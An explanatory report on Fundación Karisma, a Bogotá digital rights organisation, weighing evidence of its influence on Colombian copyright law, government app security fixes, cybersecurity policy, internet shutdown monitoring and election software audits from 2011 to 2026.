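# Fundación Karisma's influence on Colombian technology policy

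## What is Fundación Karisma, and how can its influence be judged?

Fundación Karisma is a digital rights organisation in Bogotá, Colombia. Its staff study how the Colombian state and private companies use technology, and press for changes where they think that use harms rights, including privacy, free expression and fair treatment in social assistance. They look for security flaws in government apps and websites, comment on bills and draft rules, observe election technology and take part in court cases. It is hard to establish whether the state behaves differently as a result, partly because much of the record comes from Karisma itself.

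Fundación Karisma began in 2003 as a family project. Carolina Botero, a lawyer, directed it from 2014 to 2024. In her farewell letter for the 2023 annual report (Fundación Karisma, 2024), she credits her father, Héctor Botero, with most of the founding work and describes what she took over as a small local group devoted to education through technology. She dates the formal change of mission to 2014, but the turn to technology policy began before she became director. Pilar Sáenz, a physicist and free software advocate who joined in 2012, recalled in a 2026 interview, the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 13*, that she, Botero and Juliana Soto, who handled communications, did all the advocacy at the time. A copyright bill had brought Botero and the free software activists together.

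### The Ley Lleras campaign

In April 2011 Germán Vargas Lleras, then minister of the interior and justice, took a bill on internet copyright to the Senate, accompanied by singers and actors. Internet users nicknamed it the Ley Lleras. The government's formal justification was Colombia's free trade agreement with the United States, which obliged each country to give internet companies legal incentives to help copyright owners. *El debate pendiente en Colombia sobre la protección de derechos de autor* gives the most detailed account of what followed. Karisma published the study in 2013, and its author, Cortés Castillo, worked for Karisma as a consultant.

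Sixteen of the bill's nineteen articles set up a procedure for removing material from the internet, which the drafters took from a 1998 United States law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Connection providers, hosting services and search engines would have been liable for their users' infringements unless they disabled the material as soon as someone claiming to own it sent a notice. The company then had to tell the user within 72 hours of the claim, according to the Senate's *Informe de ponencia para segundo debate al Proyecto de Ley No. 241* (2011). The user could answer with a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake, and the company had to restore the material unless the claimant produced a court order. The first draft allowed a "reasonable" time for this; senators later fixed it at 14 days.

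Cortés Castillo gives the example of a journalist who posts a critical documentary about a mayor, using a few clips from a television news programme. The broadcaster sends a notice, and the film goes offline before a judge has seen the case. The broadcaster loses nothing if its claim is mistaken. The hosting company has no authority to decide whether the clips were a legitimate use, and it has every reason to comply because hesitating could make it liable.

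Free software groups, whose members write and share programs that anyone may study and modify, objected that the bill was one-sided. Sáenz explained to the Institute of Network Cultures that it copied the controls in the American law but left out fair use, the doctrine that lets people reuse protected works for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Botero, speaking for Karisma at a Senate forum on 4 May 2011, argued that copyright is a system that includes exceptions and a public domain as well as prohibitions. She was one of many critics of the bill. The lawyer Lorenzo Villegas told the same forum that the bill endangered due process and free expression, and that the trade agreement did not require a procedure without judges. A film director and representatives of Google, Yahoo and Telefónica took similar positions. Internet users organised under the name RedPaTodos.

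A Senate committee approved the bill by seven votes to three on 14 June, but the full Senate shelved it in a couple of minutes on 16 November. Three of the senators who had voted yes in June (Roy Barreras, Juan Manuel Galán and Karime Mota) signed the proposal to shelve it. Barreras had told the committee that many opponents had an interest in defending piracy. The press release *Senado archiva proyecto sobre derechos de autor en Internet* (2011) shows him siding with free expression in November for as long as the government could not offer technical clarity. The release names no civil society organisation.

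Cortés Castillo doubts that the constitutional argument defeated the Ley Lleras, since critics had made it from the first day without changing the text. He points instead to the anger of internet users, which made the bill a political liability, to poor coordination between the copyright office and the technology ministry, which disagreed about the bill, and to the senators who changed their minds. He adds that opponents never overcame the government's claim that the bill would rescue Colombian artists. Karisma published his account even though it does not credit Karisma with the victory, which makes it more believable than most accounts of this kind. Still, even a complete record of what Botero said and wrote in 2011 would not show what the Senate would have done without her.

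The trade agreement still required Colombia to change its copyright law after the bill failed, so in 2012 Congress passed Law 1520, which critics called Ley Lleras 2. The Constitutional Court struck it down in January 2013 over a fault in how Congress had processed it. Because the ruling was about procedure, it is weak evidence that anyone's argument about rights had prevailed.

### Lines of work, leadership and money

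Since 2017 Karisma has organised its work along four lines. The first is access to knowledge and culture, including copyright. The second, autonomy and dignity, covers personal data and automated decisions. The third, civic participation, covers elections, protest and surveillance, and the fourth, social inclusion, covers gender and people whom digital services leave out. Karisma also has a digital security and privacy laboratory, K+Lab, which dates from 2017, according to *Fundación Karisma*, a 2023 profile by Artists at Risk Connection. The lab's specialists examine public websites and apps without breaking into them, and train journalists and human rights defenders to protect themselves.

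Botero stepped down in February 2024, and two colleagues, Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda, became co-directors. The organisation is mid-sized, with 39 people on its 2024 staff list. It spent about USD 434,000 in 2020, when the pandemic forced it to postpone a large conference. Spending rose to USD 667,000 in 2021, according to Fundación Karisma's *Informe de gestión 2021* (2022), and to USD 923,000 in 2023. In 2024 spending fell to USD 881,000 and income fell by about a quarter, to USD 727,000, as Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez (2025) report in *Informe de gestión 2024*. Karisma covered the difference from its institutional reserves.

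Most of Karisma's money comes from abroad. The Open Society Foundation made a large grant in 2020 for use through 2023. In 2024 the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund gave core funding, which is not tied to a particular project, and funders of specific projects included Internews, Privacy International and Global Partners Digital. Google and Meta contribute a small share, although Karisma takes positions on rules that affect both companies, and Google sided with it against the Ley Lleras. The funders Karisma listed for 2020, 2023 and 2024 do not include the technology ministry, the planning department or the election authority, so it does not seem to depend financially on the main bodies it criticises. It does depend on foreign aid. Project grants made up 66% of its income in 2024 and core funding under 10%, and Castañeda and colleagues expected both to shrink in 2025.

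### How Karisma seeks change, and from whom

Four public bodies matter most in what follows.

- MinTIC, the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies, sets policy on connectivity, digital government and digital security.
- The DNP, the National Planning Department, coordinates national policy documents and runs the Sisbén, the system that sorts households to decide who may receive social programmes.
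- The Registraduría, the national registry office, organises elections and issues identity documents.
- The Constitutional Court decides whether laws comply with the constitution and reviews selected rulings on fundamental rights.

Karisma's methods vary widely in how much public evidence of influence they leave. When K+Lab finds a security flaw, its staff can report it privately to the agency responsible and withhold the details until the agency has had time to repair it. This protects the people whose data are at risk, but it also keeps the exchange that leads to the repair private, and the agency can fix the flaw without saying who found it.

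Comments on draft rules are easier to follow, because anyone can compare the draft, the comment and the final text. Much of this work concerns CONPES documents, the national policy papers that assign tasks to public bodies. In *Perspectiva de Colombia en la revisión a 20 años de la Cumbre*, Sáenz describes how the DNP's digital development directorate prepares those on technology, taking written comments from many sectors and holding working sessions. The number of contributors makes it hard to isolate Karisma's influence. For one CONPES draft on intellectual property in 2020, Karisma brought together more than 30 people from the arts, universities and civil society, who submitted over 400 comments. Karisma also has a regular place at the country's internet governance round table with MinTIC, Google and Telefónica, where officials hear its views alongside those of companies with far larger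 budgets.

During the 2023–2024 session of Congress, Karisma tracked 54 bills that mentioned technology. Its staff also speak at hearings and meet legislators' advisers. Its observers examine the technology used in elections, including the scrutiny software that consolidates the official, legally binding count, and publish their findings. Karisma files interventions, which are opinions from a non-party, in Constitutional Court cases. It also brings its own cases through the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. Courts give reasons for their judgments, so there is a better chance of seeing which arguments counted than with most official acts.

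Press work is part of all of this. Karisma counted 222 media appearances in 2020, when its criticism of pandemic apps drew wide attention, and 109 exchanges with the media in 2023. Coverage can make a problem difficult for an agency to ignore, but it also brings in other critics, which makes it harder to tell whose pressure worked.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that Karisma changed something fall into four grades, from the strongest support to the weakest.

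- **Credited change:** the public body concerned, or an outside observer, names Karisma's work as a reason for what happened.
- **Matching change:** a public body did what Karisma had recommended, but nobody else makes the connection.
- **Change under shared pressure:** something changed after many actors had demanded it, with Karisma among them.
- **No recorded change:** Karisma made its recommendation, and no available document shows that anyone acted on it.

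Botero's part in the opposition to the Ley Lleras is well documented, but so are several other causes of the bill's defeat.

The grades describe the evidence, which can be a poor guide to the size of the effect. If an agency quietly repairs a flaw after a private warning, the public record may show only a match, or nothing at all, even if Karisma was the only reason the agency acted. Official credit can overstate Karisma's influence, since thanking a critic is an easy way for a ministry to look open. Matches also vary in quality. If Karisma asks for "more transparency" and a later decree contains a paragraph on transparency, that proves very little, because nearly everyone asks for it. An unusual and specific proposal that appears in the final text is much better evidence, provided that Karisma made it first.

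Outside observers also need to be independent of Karisma. Privacy International, which describes Karisma as an organisation that undertakes "legal and technological activism", is also one of its funders. Artists at Risk Connection, whose profile of Karisma calls it one of Latin America's leading digital rights groups, ran a workshop with it in the month the profile appeared. Both know the organisation well but have little reason to ask whether its campaigns work.

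### The trouble with Karisma's own account

Annual reports are written for funders and supporters, and they tend to emphasise achievements. Fundación Karisma's *Management report 2020* (2021) lists among its results "We succeeded in getting the online vote removed" from a draft electoral code. In the director's letter at the front, Botero is more careful and attributes that outcome to Karisma together with other civil society organisations, but a hurried reader is likely to quote the list.

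Something similar happened with a bill on digital gender violence. Karisma helped shape it in technical meetings, then turned against it as the text changed and campaigned to stop it with a coalition called Libres y Conectadas. Castañeda and colleagues write that "we" got the bill withdrawn. In the previous year's report, Fundación Karisma writes more neutrally that what appears to be the same bill lapsed in June 2024 before its final debate. Both accounts may be accurate, but Colombian bills often die because a session runs out of time, and only the neutral account allows for that possibility.

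The accounts also need checking, because two reports give different figures for core funding in 2023. The 2023 report puts it at 46.3% of that year's income, and the 2024 report puts it at 20.4%. The 2023 report gives 20.4% as the share for 2022, so somebody seems to have copied the wrong column. The error matters a little because it makes the loss of core funding in 2024 look much smaller than it was.

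The reports are still useful. They are often the only source for what Karisma did, when and with whom, and they include defeats. The 2023 edition lists a bill on planned obsolescence that never reached its first debate, and a *tutela* against a state technology contractor that Karisma lost twice. Because Karisma records its losses, its account of its activities deserves some trust. Its claims about what those activities caused still need support from someone else, ideally the agency that had to make the change.

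## What happened after Karisma reported problems to ministries and the police?

K+Lab's reports on security flaws are the fairest test of whether officials act on Karisma's findings, because each one concerns a specific defect in a specific system and the lab recorded dates. Velásquez and Labarthe's *Vulnerabilidades reportadas por el K+LAB de Karisma a entidades públicas en 2020* lists seven flaws in five public systems. Four of the systems were apps or forms that national and local governments launched during the pandemic. The fifth was the website of the immigration authority, Migración Colombia, where foreigners book appointments for visa procedures.

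### Seven flaws in five systems

Five of the flaws were cases of missing authorisation, in which an app's server sent data without checking whether the requester had a right to it. Some of these servers also numbered their records consecutively, so an attacker could have written a short program to copy one person's details after another. The other two flaws were that apps sent data over HTTP, which is unencrypted, so anyone able to observe the connection could have read it. HTTPS, the encrypted version, was already a minimum standard.

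| System | Flaws | Reported | Fixed | Karisma's publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoronApp (national government) | Missing authorisation; unencrypted traffic | 7 April 2020 | 22 April 2020 | 17 April 2020 |
| Medellín Me Cuida (Medellín) | Missing authorisation | 17 April 2020 | 23 April 2020 | 30 April 2020 |
| CaliValle Corona (Cali and its region) | Missing authorisation, in two places | 16 April 2020 | No date | 21 April 2020 |
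| GABO (Bogotá) | Unencrypted traffic | 9 June 2020 | No date | 24 June 2020 |
| Migración Colombia | Missing authorisation | 13 November 2020 | 19 November 2020 | 21 January 2021 |

CoronApp had passed a million downloads by the time Karisma reported problems with it. The immigration site exposed the information of more than 800,000 people, and one part of the site held over 4,000 sensitive documents. The Medellín form used the customer records of EPM, the city's public utility company, and anyone with a customer's contract number could see that customer's personal data.

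EPM and Migración Colombia each took six days to repair their systems, and CoronApp's developers took fifteen. Because the repairs followed private, specific warnings so quickly, the warnings probably caused them, although the dates come from Karisma alone. Velásquez and Labarthe write that the systems they examined are safer because of their reports, but they give no repair dates for Cali or Bogotá, so it is unclear whether the flaws there were fixed. The Cali flaw was arguably the worst of the seven. Anyone with a user's identity card number could retrieve everything the app held on that person, including their movements, and an attacker could have extracted the whole database in one connection.

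They also report that, when they presented their findings, they found that the responsible bodies other than EPM and the AND, the state agency that developed CoronApp, had outsourced both the software and the ability to understand it. This may explain why Cali and Bogotá did not respond, but not why Migración Colombia, which had the same weakness, responded as quickly as EPM.

Karisma's own dates do not support its claim that it waits for a repair before publishing. It published its findings on Cali five days after its warning and those on Bogotá fifteen days after, with no recorded fix in either case. It published its findings on CoronApp five days before the recorded fix, but *CoronApp_Colombia application technical analysis* (Fundación Karisma, 2020) describes the flaws as already corrected, so the later date may mark a final check. In all these cases, the lab's policy was to withhold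 the details an attacker would need, which limits the risk.

### What changed in CoronApp

CoronApp is the best documented case, though the table simplifies the order of events. On 28 March 2020 Karisma emailed the National Institute of Health, MinTIC and the AND to say it was analysing the app's data traffic. Three days later the developers released a version that used HTTPS. Karisma's full report did not go out until 7 April, so it cannot have caused that first switch. The email might have prompted it, but the developers were releasing a new version every three or four days anyway.

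The switch was also incomplete. The old server kept receiving unencrypted data from people who had not updated the app. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, found that the new server still accepted unencrypted requests too. By 17 April the developers had stopped it from accepting them, and Karisma's report is a more likely cause of this change. Access Now had also checked the lab's diagnosis of the missing authorisation and agreed with it.

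Other changes concerned privacy. The developers cut the registration form down to names, identity document and telephone numbers; it had previously asked for details such as ethnic origin. They also removed Facebook's trackers and the app's access to the phone's contacts. Fundación Karisma writes that the agencies took some of its findings into account. However, the AND defended the app's use of location, wifi and Bluetooth data, telling Karisma that it needed them to locate people with possible symptoms and anyone who had been near them.

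Between May and August 2020, K+Lab examined the iPhone version. Labarthe (2020) confirmed in *Análisis de aplicaciones en iPhone* that personal and health data were now encrypted in transit. The server also gave each user a token, a digital key that the app had to send with later requests. This closed the authorisation flaw. The app sent the phone's location only when the user filed a health report, as the permission notice promised.

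The AND fixed what it accepted as mistakes but kept most of what it regarded as policy, including the tracking. Phones exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth to record who had been near whom, and the government's server generated those identifiers. Google and Apple had designed an alternative that kept them on the phones by default, but they barred any app that asked for location from using it. Labarthe also objected to a "mobility status" that the app displayed as a green or red code and that was labelled a passport in its software. He could find no official explanation of the criteria. The government described CoronApp as voluntary but issued rules that required it for some journeys and workplaces.

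It also seems to have kept the matter from the regulator. Law 1581 of 2012 requires organisations that hold personal data to notify the data protection authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, of certain security failures. At the end of 2020 Karisma asked the AND when it had done so. Velásquez and Labarthe took the reply to mean that the agency had treated their report as a friendly alert, which did not trigger the legal duty. The law's wording, "violations of security codes", leaves some room for that view, since nobody had shown that an attacker had used the flaws. As a result, a million or more users had little chance of learning that strangers could have accessed their data.

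### An informal route through MinTIC

These exchanges were relatively calm partly because of earlier, rougher ones. K+Lab's forerunners at Karisma began testing public systems in 2016 and had reviewed four by 2019: a site for reporting stolen phones, one at the agency that compensates victims of the armed conflict, one at the tax authority, and the card system for Bogotá's buses. Labarthe (2019), in *Estudio sobre rutas de divulgación en seguridad digital*, reports reactions with varying degrees of hostility, including one in which officials raised the possibility of legal action. Arranging a meeting took from a few days to several months.

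Karisma took its findings to MinTIC, and the ministry found the right people in the agency concerned and helped to calm them. In 2017 MinTIC and the victims' agency joined Karisma in presenting their work on the agency's website, which is unusually good evidence that officials valued a report. After Karisma published its results, however, no agency ever volunteered an update on what it had done or issued a public report of its own.

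Labarthe's main objection was that this arrangement worked for hardly anyone except Karisma. Independent specialists told Karisma that they kept quiet about flaws because they feared prosecution. Colombia's computer crime law punishes unauthorised access to a system, "protected or not", with four to eight years in prison, and makes no exception for people who mean to help. Labarthe argues that someone could, in theory, commit an offence by clicking on an internal page that a search engine had indexed by mistake. He had not studied actual convictions, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

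The official alternative was to report problems to ColCERT, the government's incident response team. ColCERT asked for an encrypted email with a cumbersome form attached, and its website did not use HTTPS. It also belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and Labarthe thought this would put off activists and human rights defenders. He recommended a trusted reporting channel with a published policy, a named coordinator and less legal risk for the people using it.

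### CONPES 3995 and the OECD

The government adopted part of this a year later. In policy document 3995, CONPES (2020) told the Ministry of Defence to write a model for disclosing vulnerabilities by June 2021. The model had to name contact points, set out responsibilities and confidentiality rules, involve interested parties and consider international experience. MinTIC then had until August 2021 to promote it, so that flaws found by "a discoverer" would reach the owners of critical systems and get fixed.

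Fundación Karisma (2020) presents these tasks as its own recommendations. They resemble Labarthe's earlier proposals, and a disclosure model is specific enough for the match to be some evidence of influence. However, the passages that assign the tasks do not name Karisma, and they depart from its advice by putting the Ministry of Defence in charge and offering no legal protection to people who discover problems. CONPES allotted the Ministry of Defence none of the policy's budget of 8,342 million pesos.

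In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that Colombia had recently joined, published *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment*. According to Fundación Karisma, the OECD recognised its coordination with MinTIC as good practice. (Karisma's press release is dated 11 February 2020, which must be wrong, since it describes work done during most of that year.) This was outside recognition, but not an independent evaluation, because Botero had helped to develop the report as a member of the steering committee that represents civil society at the OECD. The recognition is better evidence of the arrangement's standing than of whether it had made Colombian systems safer.

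By February 2022 both deadlines had passed. Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios al Decreto de Ciberseguridad del MinTic* reports that Karisma had obtained only a background paper from the Ministry of Defence and a communication plan from MinTIC. In the plan, MinTIC promised a public consultation on the route for late December, but it did not take place.

### The 2022 cybersecurity decree

Karisma made that complaint while commenting on a draft decree meant to carry out the policy. MinTIC accepted comments from 1 to 18 February 2022 and issued the final text, *Decreto 338 de 2022*, on 8 March. Karisma quoted the draft at length, so readers can compare it with the final text to see what changed.

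The biggest change was to the military's role. As Karisma read the draft, the Ministry of Defence would compile an inventory of critical infrastructure and essential services, and supervise the private companies that ran them. Karisma objected to both powers. Under the final decree, MinTIC compiles the inventory, which covers public infrastructure, and private companies "may" apply the rules. These changes closely match Karisma's objections. But electricity and telephone companies also had good reason to resist military supervision, and MinTIC does not say in the decree whose comments persuaded it.

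Karisma welcomed ColCERT's move from the Ministry of Defence to MinTIC, but the 2022 comments did not cause it, because the move was already in the draft. Labarthe's 2019 criticism may have contributed, and Karisma notes that the OECD had reported its position on the subject.

Karisma's smaller requests had mixed results. It asked MinTIC to replace the definition of digital security as a state of "normality and tranquillity", a phrase Karisma found military in tone. MinTIC kept the phrase but deleted a reference to cyberdefence capabilities from the same sentence. Karisma also asked for human rights to come first among the decree's principles, and MinTIC moved them from eleventh place to ninth. It strengthened that principle by giving preference to the solution that best protects rights, though not in Karisma's wording. MinTIC ignored Karisma's argument that such far-reaching rules needed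 an act of Congress.

Karisma got very little on vulnerability disclosure, the subject it knew best. MinTIC defines "vulnerability" in the decree, as it had in the draft, but the articles on governance and incident response cover only incidents and the exchange of information between public bodies, operators and response teams. They create no procedure for an outsider to report a vulnerability and no protection from prosecution for doing so.

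### Can any researcher use a formal route now?

Karisma still had its own channel for reporting problems. Its *Declaración de Karisma para la cuarta sesión sustantiva de OEWG-ONU* (2023), a statement to a United Nations working group on digital security, describes a "de facto" route through MinTIC that now included a response protocol at ColCERT. Karisma and the ministry had begun talks that year about using it as a pilot for more complex systems, and Karisma said the ministry had acknowledged this before Congress. Karisma hoped that companies and independent researchers would eventually be able to use the route directly, which implies that they could not yet do so in March 2023, almost two years after the deadline for the national model.

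It is unclear whether the pilot led to a formal reporting route open to everyone by 2025 or 2026. MinTIC's more recent instructions, *Lineamientos De Gestión de incidentes de seguridad de la información* (2025), are written for public bodies and their suppliers. Each body should have a single contact point for reports, which an outside researcher might be able to use. It must also pass serious incidents to ColCERT. The reporting instructions include no separate procedure for independent researchers, but MinTIC or ColCERT could have set one up elsewhere.

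The guidelines bear on the old dispute with the AND. MinTIC tells public bodies to report incidents that affect personal data to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio. It classifies vulnerable systems as incidents, along with services open to the public that could reveal sensitive information. Read this way, the guidelines would make it harder for an agency to treat a report like Karisma's on CoronApp as a friendly alert. An agency could still argue that a flaw nobody exploited had not "affected" the data, and Velásquez and Labarthe had asked the government to settle that point.

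### The police and the connectivity drop in Cali

Much less evidence is available on the police. None of the five systems in the 2020 record belonged to them. The clearest criticism is in Labarthe's 2019 study, which covers the incident reporting page of the National Police's cyber centre. He found the button hard to see because it was at the bottom of the page, in green letters on a partly green background. Users also had to create a detailed personal profile before reporting anything. He considered the centre's link to the Ministry of Defence another deterrent, as he did ColCERT's.

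It is not clear whether the police changed the page. ColCERT's transfer to MinTIC addressed the objection about military control, but only for that team. In 2023, Fundación Karisma described to the United Nations a reporting route through MinTIC and ColCERT, and did not mention a police body. The director of the National Police sits on the national digital security committee that MinTIC created in the 2022 decree, while civil society may occasionally be invited to attend.

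The official response to criticism of surveillance purchases is even harder to assess. Sáenz told the Institute of Network Cultures that the state had depended heavily on surveillance systems from the Spanish company Mollitiam and had contracts with Israeli firms. She did not identify the agencies that bought the systems or say how officials responded, so her criticism is not evidence of how the police react to Karisma's work.

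Karisma went to MinTIC again over internet access during the 2021 national strike. Sáenz recalled that at the most critical moments of the protests in Cali, the city's internet signal fell by 20% to 30%, according to measurements from IODA, a project that monitors internet connections around the world. NetBlocks, another international observatory, also reported the drop. Karisma checked the measurements, wrote reports and opened a process with the ministry. It argued that the public should know whether the state can cut connections, and when and why it does so.

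Two sets of measurements make it likely that the drop was real, but they do not show who or what caused it. Damaged equipment, a power failure or an order could each produce a fall of that size, so the ministry's answer mattered. Sáenz does not report an answer, and nothing in her account suggests that the process led to a disclosure rule. Karisma responded by building its own monitoring. A small project at K+Lab grew into the Internet Shutdown Observatory, which develops methods for detecting cuts and also documents blocks by Coljuegos, the gambling regulator.

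## Did the election authority and the planning department act on its recommendations?

The Registraduría has partly acted on Karisma's recommendations. In 2026 an outside organisation examined the source code of its election software, and the Registraduría published a summary of the results after years of keeping such audits confidential. Karisma had asked for independent, public audits since 2018, though many others had asked for them too. The DNP seems less responsive. In August 2025, five years after publishing a study that criticised the Sisbén, Karisma said the formula behind the system was still confidential.

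### Watching software and auditing it

Colombians vote on paper, and officials at each polling table write the result on a form. Scrutiny commissions then scan the forms, type the figures into a program and add them up, first locally, then by municipality and department, and pass their totals to the next level on a CD. The National Electoral Council (CNE), a separate body from the Registraduría, completes the count and declares the winners. In 2022 the lower commissions used a program owned by Disproel, a private consortium. The CNE used a new program that the Registraduría had bought from the Spanish company Indra.

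A demonstration of such a program shows whether it adds up correctly that day, with data the organisers chose. Observers cannot tell whether a person with access to the server could change a total, or whether the program can do things that nobody demonstrated. An auditor looks for these problems by reading the source code (the instructions that programmers write), inspecting the servers and databases, and testing their defences. Karisma's *Informe de la observación primera vuelta presidencial Colombia 2022* (2022) explains that this takes time, several kinds of expertise and complete access.

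Karisma had little access to the election software's code in 2022. The Registraduría accredited its staff as "auditors" but showed them Indra's code in only two half-hour sessions. They could not copy any of the program's 1,535 files or run tests. Two days before the first round of the presidential election, the Registraduría offered to show observers Disproel's code if they left their phones in a box and signed a confidentiality contract. Karisma's staff walked out, arguing that observers who may not talk about what they saw serve only to make the organiser look transparent.

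In a short session in March 2022, K+Lab found a double vulnerability in Indra's code. It kept the details out of Karisma's *Informe preliminar de la observación técnica a las elecciones legislativas de 2022* (2022) and reported them through MinTIC, as it had done with other agencies. When its staff checked the code again on 24 May, five days before the presidential vote, the flaw was still there. The flaw had come from Disproel's program, which the lower commissions were about to use. This is the clearest case of the election authorities leaving a specific Karisma finding unresolved, although Karisma is the only source for this account.

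### The requests of 2018 and 2022

Karisma made its first detailed proposal in February 2018 with the Misión de Observación Electoral (MOE), a Colombian organisation that monitors elections. A 2011 law already allowed parties and observers to accredit systems auditors, but the Registraduría had never settled what those auditors could examine. Sáenz, López and Hernández (2018) drew up a protocol for them and called for a professional audit, independent of the Registraduría, with public results. They also recommended that parties, oversight bodies and observers receive a copy of the source code, and that programmers stop changing it at least two months before the vote.

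By May 2022 Karisma had made ten requests. The main one was for an "independent, technical and public" audit, contracted early enough for the auditors to get to every part of the system. Until there was one, Karisma wanted the Registraduría to publish the reports it had already paid for, without details that would help an attacker. Karisma also asked for better access for observers, including a timetable, staff who could answer technical questions and enough time to read all the code. It wanted the Registraduría to stop calling demonstrations audits and to stop treating a supplier's intellectual property as a reason for secrecy.

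| Request | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent technical audit | External audit of doubtful depth | External audit, contracted late | Two external audits, at least one including source code |
| Published audit reports | No | No | A summary of one audit |
| Better access to code for observers | Brief sessions, some under a confidentiality contract | Level of access left undefined | Planned sessions for parties and international missions |

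### Confidential audits in 2022 and 2023

The Registraduría did hire an external auditor for 2022, the Colombian firm JAHV McGregor. It added Indra's program to the contract on 10 March, three days before the congressional elections. A source gave Karisma a 108-page preliminary report, which contained no findings or recommendations. Four auditors had worked for less than a month, mostly from Indra's documents, and Indra had run the technical tests itself. Indra staff told Karisma that McGregor had written a longer technical report, which might have been better, but Karisma never saw it.

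The Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections, had similar doubts. Its experts obtained another McGregor document, dated two days before the presidential runoff. Its report, *Analizando las Elecciones Presidenciales de Colombia 2022* (2022), describes the document as closer to a description of good auditing practice than an audit report. The document had no auditor's signature and identified no software versions, vulnerabilities or improvements. The Registraduría told the Center's mission that parties had seen the audit reports, but the parties the mission consulted denied this.

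This is good outside support for Karisma's criticism, since the mission's experts read the document themselves. Their remarks on access are less independent and may partly repeat Karisma's. The experts report complaints from parties and civil society of "permanent improvisation" by the Registraduría, a phrase Karisma had used in March.

The CNE also wanted a second audit, by international auditors, and asked for money to fund it. The government transferred the funds to the Registraduría on 2 May 2022, but the plan failed three weeks later because there was too little time and the Procuraduría, which supervises public officials, warned that a second audit might mean paying twice for the same work. The Carter Center's experts blamed the CNE for asking so late.

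Karisma's smaller requests had little more success that spring. In March it had asked for a timetable of observation sessions by the first week of April, but in late May the Registraduría was still sending invitations only a few hours ahead. Karisma also asked the Registraduría to stop encrypting the code it stores for possible investigations. Officials, the supplier and party auditors each chose part of a long password and wrote it on a sticky note, so one mistake could make the code permanently unreadable. At one session McGregor's auditor failed several times to unlock the file, and participants had to correct two of the five notes. Karisma raised the risk again on 25 May. Participants tested the password that day, but they retyped their own parts instead of using the notes, which were what needed testing.

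Karisma still did not claim that the count was rigged. It told voters that anyone could use the complete paper trail to check what had happened, although they would have to do so slowly and by hand.

The Registraduría hired McGregor again for the local elections of October 2023, under conditions that were in some ways worse. It awarded the contract about two and a half months before the vote, compared with four months for 2022, and candidate registration had already closed when the auditors began. The initial price rose from USD 2.8 million to USD 4.8 million. According to MOE's *Monitoreo y hallazgos sobre la contratación de bienes y servicios electorales* (2024), both contracts had confidentiality clauses, and no public report of findings or corrections followed either election. The MOE also considered the parties' audits closer to observation, because the plans allowed too little time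 and did not define access to the code. This is nearly identical to Karisma's argument, but the MOE had helped to develop that argument, so its agreement adds little. Its evidence on dates and prices is stronger because it comes from public contracts.

### The international audit of 2026

The 2026 elections brought the largest change. In December 2025 the Registraduría signed an agreement with CAPEL, the electoral advice centre of the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, for an audit worth 25,432 million pesos. The CNE hired McGregor for a separate audit worth 34,800 million pesos, the first it had contracted itself. Karisma had argued in 2022 that the CNE needed the money and freedom to contract its own audits. Ávila, Zárate Acosta and Castro Guzmán (2026), who compared the contracts for the MOE, found that McGregor had to run controlled attacks on the systems, look for flaws, and equip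 a room in Bogotá where party auditors could work.

CAPEL reviewed source code, ran penetration tests and checked the servers. Before the congressional vote it recorded 12 technical findings, which are proven departures from a standard that require a correction plan. It classed most of them as low risk because other controls reduced the danger, and reported that the Registraduría had corrected the serious ones. The systems stayed available throughout election day, and their defences blocked more than 30 million malicious requests. These results appear in the Instituto Interamericano de Derechos Humanos' *Informe estado de situación* (2026), which the Registraduría posted on its website.

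This is progress from McGregor's 108 pages, which contained no findings. The auditor found faults and then checked the repairs, as Karisma had wanted. It also matters that the Registraduría published anything, because in July 2022 the technical reports by CAPEL and the other foreign specialists who had attended its tests that year were still unpublished.

The publication falls well short of Karisma's request, though. CAPEL's document opens with a notice that it is not an audit report and does not replace the reports delivered to the Registraduría. It gives the number and severity of the findings but does not explain what was wrong, so readers cannot judge whether "low risk" was a fair description or whether the vulnerability from 2022 was among the twelve. It covers only the congressional elections and the party primaries held with them. CAPEL planned a new audit for the presidential election.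 It is unclear whether the Registraduría has published those results or whether the CNE has published McGregor's.

CAPEL's independence is also debatable, because the Registraduría chose it without a competition and the same agreement made it both auditor and adviser. Most auditors depend on the body that pays them, so this does not discredit the work, but it is a good reason to want the full reports. Timing remained a problem too. The two bodies signed the agreement on 23 December, about eleven weeks before the vote, so the auditors had little time to finish before the two-month freeze that Karisma and the MOE had proposed.

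Access improved mainly for party observers. CAPEL was to help organise source code sessions for party representatives and international technical missions. Ávila and colleagues describe those sessions without mentioning domestic observers such as Karisma. For the presidential runoff, Centro Carter (2026) found that the Registraduría held weekly meetings with parties and gave documented answers to their questions. Parties could also download results from any of about 3,000 scrutiny commissions as the count proceeded. The mission called the results system reliable and fully traceable, but its statement does not assess the source code audits.

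### Who else was pressing the Registraduría?

Political parties had complained about the software before Karisma did. In 2014 the Centro Democrático party tried to audit it and reported that it knew of no independent certification. The Registraduría had been hiring external auditors since 2006, so Karisma can take credit at most for the depth or publication of an external audit, not for its existence.

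The strongest legal pressure came from the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court. On 8 February 2018 it ruled on a complaint by MIRA, a small party that had lost Senate seats in 2014. The judges found sabotage in 3,630 records from 1,412 polling tables. Experts could not reconstruct how it had happened, partly because the contractors had deleted the original files three months after the election, as their contract required. The court told the electoral authorities to acquire vote-counting software for the state, make every step traceable and keep the activity logs.

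The Registraduría left a court's instructions only partly fulfilled for five years. It bought Indra's program for the national count, but the lower commissions still used private software in 2022. The Registraduría used private software again in 2023 because the program, which had cost 27,000 million pesos, was not suitable for local elections. Since the Registraduría did not fully follow even a court's instructions, Karisma's recommendations had little chance of working alone.

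In March 2022, badly designed forms and errors in filling them in and transmitting them affected about half a million votes for the left-wing Pacto Histórico in the preliminary count. The official count corrected the problem, but politicians on the left and right began to warn of fraud. Gustavo Petro, the Pacto Histórico's candidate, won the presidency that year and was still alleging possible fraud during the 2026 campaign. The Registraduría had good reason to seek a foreign auditor whose name might reassure people, regardless of what Karisma recommended.

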